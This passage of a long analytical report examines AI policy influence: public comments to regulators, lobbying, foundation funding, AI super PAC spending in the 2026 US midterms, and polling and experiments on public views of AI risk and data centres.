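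Among comments of equal length, those from businesses had fewer citations than those from any other group except individuals, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with evidence. Comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

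Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. This counts against the simplest version of the fear, but the comparison is between comments of equal length. In their model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business could match a university by writing twice as much, which is easy for a company with a large legal department. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other type of organisation. Information capture depends on the total amount of material an agency has to read, and the study does not compare those totals.

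The business category is also broad. It includes any company that commented, whether it builds AI models, buys them or competes with them, so the average is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google in particular. Many companies also speak through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A company might leave the legal argument to its association and send a short letter of its own.

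About 56% of the organisations in the study cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so the practice is not limited to industry. Organisations that submit more comments have more chances to cite themselves, which probably explains part of the concentration. The researchers could identify who wrote a research article more reliably than who wrote a website, so they may have missed more self-citations by businesses than by universities.

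When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. But the business figure is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all research commenters cited.

The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to a policymaker, from "issue advocates", who narrow them. Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cited many kinds of source. That reading is generous, because a campaign group can cite a law, a news story and a research paper that all support the same demand, and the researchers did not examine what each citation was for.

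### The comments that the study left out

The researchers collected 13,698 comments and discarded 10,452 of them for being shorter than two pages. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of the discarded comments, and most of the rest were form comments with a median length of 113 words. The researchers also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns. In one pair, an animator and a small-business owner objected in almost the same words that AI companies had trained systems on their work without consent or payment.

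Excluding short comments makes sense in a study of citations, because few people cite research in a paragraph. But it leaves the study with only about a fifth of the comments and makes businesses look like the largest group, although individuals far outnumbered them. The animator's letter contained information that regulators might not find in a research paper, namely that someone who had made a decent living until recently no longer could. A study of what the public told the government about AI would need to start with the excluded comments.

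Agencies may not change much in response to either kind of comment. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules from legal challenges.

### Three governments ask the public

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines who responded to AI consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, and whether their responses made any difference.

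| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with open weights | National AI roadmap |
| Time to respond | Nine weeks | Five weeks | Just over a week |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, companies 24% | Individuals 74%, companies 9% | Academics 58%, private sector 25% |

The Australian percentages cover the 447 submissions the government published. Australia received roughly one response for every 50,000 residents, and the United States about one for every million. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people without professional knowledge could answer. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on social media five days before it closed, and one respondent had trouble finding the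 draft. These conditions gave a large advantage to people who follow AI policy for a living.

Aaronson and Moreno used a standard scale of public participation and concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been responsive. Their evidence is strongest for Colombia, where the ministry published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said that comments had improved the roadmap, but its structure and content were the same as in the draft.

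The verdict seems harsh on Australia, where officials also held roundtables and a virtual town hall, answered particular submissions, and set up a temporary expert group that some respondents had asked for. The American case is harder to judge. Many anonymous commenters wanted the government to leave open models alone, and the agency's report advised against restricting them at that stage. But companies such as Meta wanted the same thing, and the agency did not explain which comments had influenced it, so its advice does not prove that either group swayed the outcome.

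### What lobbying reports reveal

Companies that do not get what they want from a public consultation can still lobby officials in private. For 2025, the last full year of filings, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold in the year Congress first considered a ban on state AI laws. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, but its total is not comparable because it also covers lobbying on children's safety, privacy, advertising and competition.

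American lobbying reports do not break down total spending by subject. They list the bills and topics that lobbyists discussed and name the chambers or agencies they contacted, but not the individual officials. They also do not have to state which side the company took. For instance, a report could show that Anthropic had lobbied on AI legislation, but not the contents of its draft bill, which became public only through a leak.

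A good deal of influence also falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client. A chief executive who visits Washington twice a year may therefore not be listed as a lobbyist, even if they have more influence than anyone who is. The federal reports also omit grants to think tanks, most public advertising, and lobbying in state capitals, where legislators have passed the most important American AI laws.

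Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes lobbying as the continuation of election spending once the winners take office. A legislator who remembers what a company's allies spent in the last campaign may listen more carefully to the company's lobbyist, but neither lobbying records nor election spending records would show that this had happened.

### Who pays for AI safety work

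Most lobbying money comes from companies with products to sell, while the main funder of AI safety research and advocacy is a foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The total of more than $530 million that Justen reported covers about ten years, an average of roughly $50 million a year. Some of the money went to institutions that now advise governments, including $55 million in 2019 to start CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The foundation also funded a fellowship programme that places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics see the programme as a way to put sympathetic people close to policymakers, while its defenders point out that Congress employs very few people who understand AI.

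Half a billion dollars is a large sum for a small research field, but not for the AI industry. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its November 2026 listing, more than 150 times as much. Still, $50 million a year is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spend on federal lobbying. The foundation can therefore greatly influence which experts are available to advise legislators, even though it cannot compete with companies at building AI. US law bars charitable foundations from financing election campaigns, so its grants could not simply replace the money its allies give to super PACs.

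The foundation's ties to Anthropic's founders are older than the company. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. Both men then worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. The Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic a few years later. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, also invested in that round.

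These ties create a conflict of interest even if everyone involved acts honestly. A grant-maker may be reluctant to finance a campaign against a company run by relatives and old friends. The foundation's public list of grants doesn't show whether that has happened, because it omits rejected applications. Independent reviewers could compare successful and unsuccessful applicants to see whether critics of Anthropic did worse than others with equally good proposals.

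This conflict of interest may grow, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is largely company shares. If they give much of it to AI safety, researchers who examine Anthropic could come to rely on funding whose value depends on the company's share price.

### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

The US congressional elections of November 2026 were the first to draw heavy spending from groups formed to fight over AI. The table below combines the donors, aims and results that Gage lists with details from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

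| Group | Main donors | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Won mainly in safe seats and lost in three competitive ones |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its non-profit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Binding rules for the most capable models, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
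| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | All six of its targets lost |

Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's methods. The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, built a huge fund, used it to punish a few opponents and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future and Fairshake shared a strategist, according to Citation Needed, researcher Molly White's newsletter. Leading the Future and Public First each have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, so a donor can help candidates from both parties without either party's voters noticing.

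Some of the money is hard to trace. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First's non-profit arm from spending the company's gift on elections, but the gift can still help a campaign indirectly if it covers costs that other donors would otherwise have met. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge also found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

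### How much they spent

Published totals range from about $50 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and groups that need not name donors | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Super PAC spending on 68 congressional seats | White's tracker, according to Stan |
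| $72.3 million | Super PAC spending up to 6 November | Transformer's tracker, according to Gage |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |

The largest figure measures what donors gave, and the others measure what committees spent on particular candidates. A committee may save a gift for a later election, and a non-profit may spend it on general advertising, which the other figures exclude. Transfers between committees can also inflate totals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had transferred $10 million to each of its two party committees. Adding up the income of all three would count that $20 million twice.

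Of the $72.3 million, $27.9 million came from the industry-aligned side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger regulation. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the data come from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and update every six hours. But the industry figure looks too low. Citation Needed had already counted $24.7 million from the Leading the Future network in July. The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Together, these come to about $35 million, not counting the industry's other allies.

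Estimates for one Senate race differ in the same direction. Transformer's tracker showed $3.2 million of industry-aligned money behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nearly $4.1 million, and Stan reported $4.8 million. Transformer's tracker therefore probably missed some of the industry's spending. If all of the difference between the two national totals came from the industry, its share rises to $34.6 million, close to the $35 million above. Post-election reports to the FEC, due on 3 December, may change these numbers again.

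On either count, the advocates of regulation spent more on candidates than the industry's allies did, but they did not necessarily have more money. Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent, and the industry's non-profit group, Build American AI, had roughly $50 million that these totals leave out. Such omissions are common in American elections. Brennan Center researchers found that groups with undisclosed donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024. FEC records also exclude state elections, where Meta and Google have funded their own super PACs, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

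### One primary in New York

More than two-fifths of the primary spending was for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher in the June primary.

The industry spent $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Leading the Future could claim that it had defeated a leading advocate of regulation. But Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reason to describe his defeat that way, but the industry's behaviour is consistent with his claim. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone on contested general election races. Campaign finance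 experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Who won in November

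Leading the Future's candidates lost the three competitive seats that Gage lists. Graham lost in South Carolina to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint lost in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The $509,000 for Buckhout that White attributes to Leading the Future went to her primary, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative ally of the industry, backed Republicans in the Senate races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

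Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones. The winners included Manny Rutinel, who beat a sitting Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's two main AI safety bills. Its Republicans lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida, and the main exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat Public First's Republican, so voters there were not simply punishing candidates who took the industry's money.

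The two populist groups together claim 11 wins from 11 attempts. Both opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans.

A group's win rate in elections depends heavily on which races it enters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, which boasted that about 92% of its candidates had won. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway, and those candidates may still be grateful. Groups that attack politicians can raise theirs by choosing targets who are already likely to lose.

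### Why a Democratic wave hides the effect of money

Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Even if AI money had not changed any results, Leading the Future would have lost all three of its competitive races, because it backed Republicans in each. Public First's Democrats would have done well and its Republicans badly, and nearly all the populist groups' targets would have lost. This is very close to what happened, so the results alone give no reason to think that the money had any effect.

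The cryptocurrency industry's experience supports this explanation, because that industry failed in much the same way on the same night, with a different product and more than twice the budget. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent $125.5 million to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes election night as a sweeping win for Democrats and an enormous loss for the crypto industry. In Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million to help Husted and stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown, but Brown won.

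Anger about AI may also have helped cause the wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that opposition to data centres influenced important races, and Andrews thought the subject would help her. But voters usually turn against the president's party in midterms, and in 2026 they had many other reasons to do so. To separate these causes, researchers could compare the swing in districts where AI groups spent money with that in similar districts where they did not. They would also have to account for the groups choosing races after seeing polls.

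Jimmy Gomez of California, the only Democrat among the populist targets, lost in an excellent year for his party, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance may have contributed, although one race cannot show how much.

The advertisements make it even harder to read the results as a verdict on AI. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* notes that most of them are about healthcare, the cost of living or corruption and don't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic committee praised Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". An advertisement in Texas promoted a Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior".

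### The votes on data centres

Local referendums are better evidence, because they asked voters about data centres directly. Gage reports that voters voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures in ten states. Almost 20 of these were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A party swing cannot easily explain this result, since people could vote against a data centre whichever party they supported.

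The 41 places were not typical of the country, however. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local people have already organised against a project, so towns that welcome data centres are likely to be missing. The votes were also as much about land, water, noise and electricity bills as about AI. Someone who votes against a data centre may use a chatbot every day and have no opinion about superintelligence. Organised opponents of data centres can win local votes almost everywhere they try, but these results do not measure support for a federal licensing law or a halt to AI research.

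### What spending shows about priorities

Leading the Future put policy ahead of party. By July its network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed. It had spent another $8 million opposing Democrats, and nearly all of that must have gone to the campaign against Bores. In the general election it mostly backed candidates who were sure to win, which is sensible for a group that wants allies in the next Congress whichever party controls it.

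A super PAC can also influence legislators without winning elections. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a strict AI bill, and no record would show that decision. November's losses probably weakened this deterrent. Leading the Future says it is planning for several elections and will be back in 2028.

Anthropic's $40 million gift was more than ten times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025, so the company clearly cares a great deal about regulation. The gift doesn't show why, because Amodei's stated fears and Anthropic's commercial interests both favour binding rules, and he would probably have made the same gift whichever motive was stronger. The same is true of Andreessen, whose principles and investments both favour light regulation.

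Gifts that go against the donor's interests are more informative. The AI industry employees who support Guardrails Alliance are paying to make their own industry's money unwelcome in politics, which could hurt them if it leads to stricter laws. Anthropic could provide similar evidence by continuing to fund a campaign for a rule that would delay its own next model but not its rivals' models.

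## Experiments and polls: what the public takes from the debate

People use advertisements, open letters and television interviews to try to change minds, but records of who paid for or signed them do not show whether they work. Experimenters can test this by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups of people and comparing their answers. Pollsters measure what people already think, and their results depend heavily on the questions they ask.

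### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics who focus on the harms AI already causes argue that talk of extinction distracts people from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

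Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening lines of its article. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third experiment, they asked all three questions.

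The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
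| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible, with a rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. In February the same headlines also made immediate harm seem more plausible, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from it.

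The fall of 0.42 in May comes closest to supporting the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a small rise. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the May participants were British, which may explain some of the difference.

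These results refute the idea that such warnings generally lower public concern about present harms. Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the distraction argument, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Hoes put the finding more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

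The experiments did not test whether warnings of extinction divert money, legislators' time or news space from present harms. The record from 2023 is mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed days earlier, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, a few months after the pause letter, the Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Work on present harms still received some attention and money, but nobody knows how much it would have received without the warnings.

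Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins for the claim that alarmist news coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. If that is right, commentators who focus on catastrophe reach a large audience, but they have not persuaded it to share their priorities. In June 2024, a year after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Hoes and Gilardi's participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even right after reading only about existential harms.

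### Long arguments, trusted messengers and party cues

Hearing an argument at length may change people's views more than reading headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from developing advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject changed their views less.

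An audience that chooses to spend an evening on existential risk is unusually receptive, and this one's starting estimate was already ten times the 5% median that AI Impacts found among AI researchers in 2023. A before-and-after survey also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker, the mood of the room or a wish to please the organisers. Field's short passages were a harder test, and they barely changed the views of machine-learning researchers.

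A warning can also frighten people without making them want a new law. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust in government, trust in AI companies and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Like Field's questionnaire, such a survey can show which opinions go together, but not whether one causes another.

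None of these studies ran the experiment needed to compare messengers. Researchers would need to show different groups the same warning, attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei or a pastor, for example. They would also need to ask about regulation again some weeks later, because people often forget a message they have seen only once.

Party leaders may influence public opinion on AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, an Associated Press poll put the figures at 54% and 76%. The gap between the parties had grown from 5 points to 22. This is consistent with Republicans following Trump, but the two polls used different samples and slightly different questions. A stronger test would be to tell a random half of Republican respondents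 Trump's position before asking all of them for their own.

### What people mean by "too fast"

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the September poll, which has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly. Other polls found similar majorities earlier in the year, including those reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

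| Poll | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | The use of AI | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not given |
| Pew, February 2026 | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI's development | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not given |

The majority choosing "too quickly" was almost the same size in the Pew and AP-NORC polls, despite their different wording. Pew reported a separate "not sure" group, and its shares for "about right" and "too slowly" were smaller. This suggests that people without a firm view do not make up most of that majority. But the polls were seven months apart, and the July break-ins at OpenAI may have raised concern between them.

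People can give the same answers to the three questions and still have very different demands. A teacher who dislikes students' use of chatbots can say that AI use is moving too fast without having an opinion about training runs. People who think development is too fast may also want rules rather than a halt. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. The first option appeals partly because it offers both progress and regulation, so more of them might have supported a pause if asked about it alone.

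### How far away is the data centre?

Opinions on data centres depend much more on the wording. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Alex Lundry (2026) collected examples after the midterm elections. In one, Stockton University found that New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

Mentioning the cost has a similar effect. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to respondents' energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. A developer can accurately quote the 37% figure from this poll, and an opponent the 12% figure.

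Lundry found the same pattern in the local referendums of November 2026. The side that wanted restrictions won an average of 76% of the vote where the ballot text contained the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. The measures also differed in substance, so the wording probably does not explain the whole gap.

By November, opposition to local data centers was large under almost any question wording. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed having one built in their community, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate race. Lundry gives the national figure as 76%, with 62% of Republicans opposed. The NBC News exit poll also found 76%, but American networks have often shared an exit poll, so the matching figures may come from the same interviews.

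### A major factor for most voters, or the top issue for 3%

It is less clear whether this opposition affected how people voted. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) contrasts this with an October NBC poll in which only 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who put the share of voters driven mainly by AI at 1%, the lowest for any option he offered.

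An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot helps explain these differences. In an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters, the firm asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much.

| What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|
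| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? (TrueDot, first half) | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| How big a factor were AI and data centres? (NBC exit poll) | 56% "crucial" or "major" |
| Did candidates' positions influence you at all, and if so how much? (TrueDot, second half) | 33% said they had an influence |
| How big a factor were AI data centres? (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% "crucial" |
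| Which issue was most important in your vote? (TrueDot) | 3% data centres |
| What drove your vote? (Buchanan's firm, Cygnal) | 1% AI |

The table paraphrases the questions. The 24-point gap between the two halves of TrueDot's sample is far too large to be chance in groups of nearly 1,000 people. Asking how much something mattered implies that it did, and many people give it some credit out of politeness. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the experiment is convincing regardless of who paid for it, because TrueDot assigned the two wordings at random.

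The exit poll figure also looks less impressive beside the others from the same poll. Voters could call any number of issues crucial or major, and 90% said this of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. Questions about a single top issue, by contrast, understate concern because respondents must choose between related issues. Reason points out that voters' main complaint about data centres is the price of electricity, which many of them would count under the cost of living. A voter angry about a power bill could choose "cost of living" instead of data centres, which 3% chose. TrueDot's one-in-three figure is probably the fairest single estimate of how many voters the subject influenced, though people are not always good judges of what influenced them.

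### Whose worries the public shares

AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Politicians of both parties argue that America must win a race with China, but the public rated competing with China lowest of these aims.

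Jobs and household costs recur as concerns in other polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Politico's respondents worried most often about higher electricity costs (29%), blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). According to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), 53% of Americans were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

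These worries most resemble those of populist opponents, who also talk about work, bills and land. The public also shares their distrust of politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians who "aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centres themselves had. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

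"Human control" covers concerns about a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, a weapon that chooses its own targets and a program that refuses a loan without a person checking the decision. Its high rating therefore does not necessarily show support for commentators who focus on catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm, but they could still want people to stay in control.

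Experts and the public agree more about regulation than about risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulating AI, but the voters considered risks to society as a whole more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The two groups also seem to worry about different things, since few of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named jobs as their greatest worry.

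### Why every group can cite a poll

Most people have not had to choose between the groups' proposals, so they can agree with parts of several. They may want more regulation but doubt that officials can do it well. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% said the government had "not gone far enough" in regulating AI. In the Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. Institution builders can cite the Pew result to support their position, and accelerationists can cite the Fox News result.

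| Group | A finding it can cite | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-focused commentators | About 80% think keeping AI under human control is highly important | Whether they have superintelligence in mind |
| Developers | 3% call data centres their most important issue | How many of the rest would vote against one |
| Technical researchers | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Who should slow it down, and how |
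| Institution builders | 58% said in 2024 that regulation had not gone far enough | Which rules they want |
| Critics of present harms | People rate immediate harms as likelier than existential ones | Which of those harms should come first |
| Accelerationists | 63% doubt that the government can regulate AI properly | Whether they would prefer no regulation |
| Sceptics | People rate existential harm as less likely than AI's benefits | How small a risk they would accept |
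| Populist opponents | 76% oppose a data centre in their community | Whether they object to AI itself |

Campaigners can also choose whom to ask. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, an advocacy group, cited a poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres. In September, AP-NORC had found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more. Both results can be accurate, because the poll Climate Power cited asked voters in battleground areas about data centres, while AP-NORC asked all adults about AI in general.

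### Broad support and low priority

A legislator risks little by voting against a popular AI law if few voters will remember the vote at the next election. The companies affected will remember it, as will donors and campaigners on both sides. Broad but weak support therefore gives organised groups a good deal of freedom to settle details such as who tests a model and whether a federal law overrides state ones. It also makes it easy for Congress to pass a law that is called AI regulation but changes very little, because most voters will not read it.

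Voters can support strong rules on AI even if they give the issue low priority. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Legislators who want strict rules for other reasons can expect the public to approve, but they have less reason to hurry because voters will not reward them much. When TrueDot asked voters what Washington should make a priority in 2027, 10% chose data centres, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery prices.

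Advocates can respond by linking their proposals to something voters already care about. This is easiest for populist opponents, who complain about electricity bills, which are part of the cost of living. It is harder for people who want limits on training runs, because the risk of extinction doesn't affect household expenses. If they win support by talking about jobs and power prices, they may get laws on retraining and electricity rates instead of a slowdown.

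Priorities can change quickly, though. Data centres had more supporters than opponents in Politico's poll at the start of 2026, but by November three-quarters of voters opposed having one built locally. The questions and samples differed, but hardly by enough to explain the reversal. By then, many more people had a specific data centre to object to. An AI failure that disrupted hospitals or bank accounts could make testing and licensing laws an equally concrete issue.
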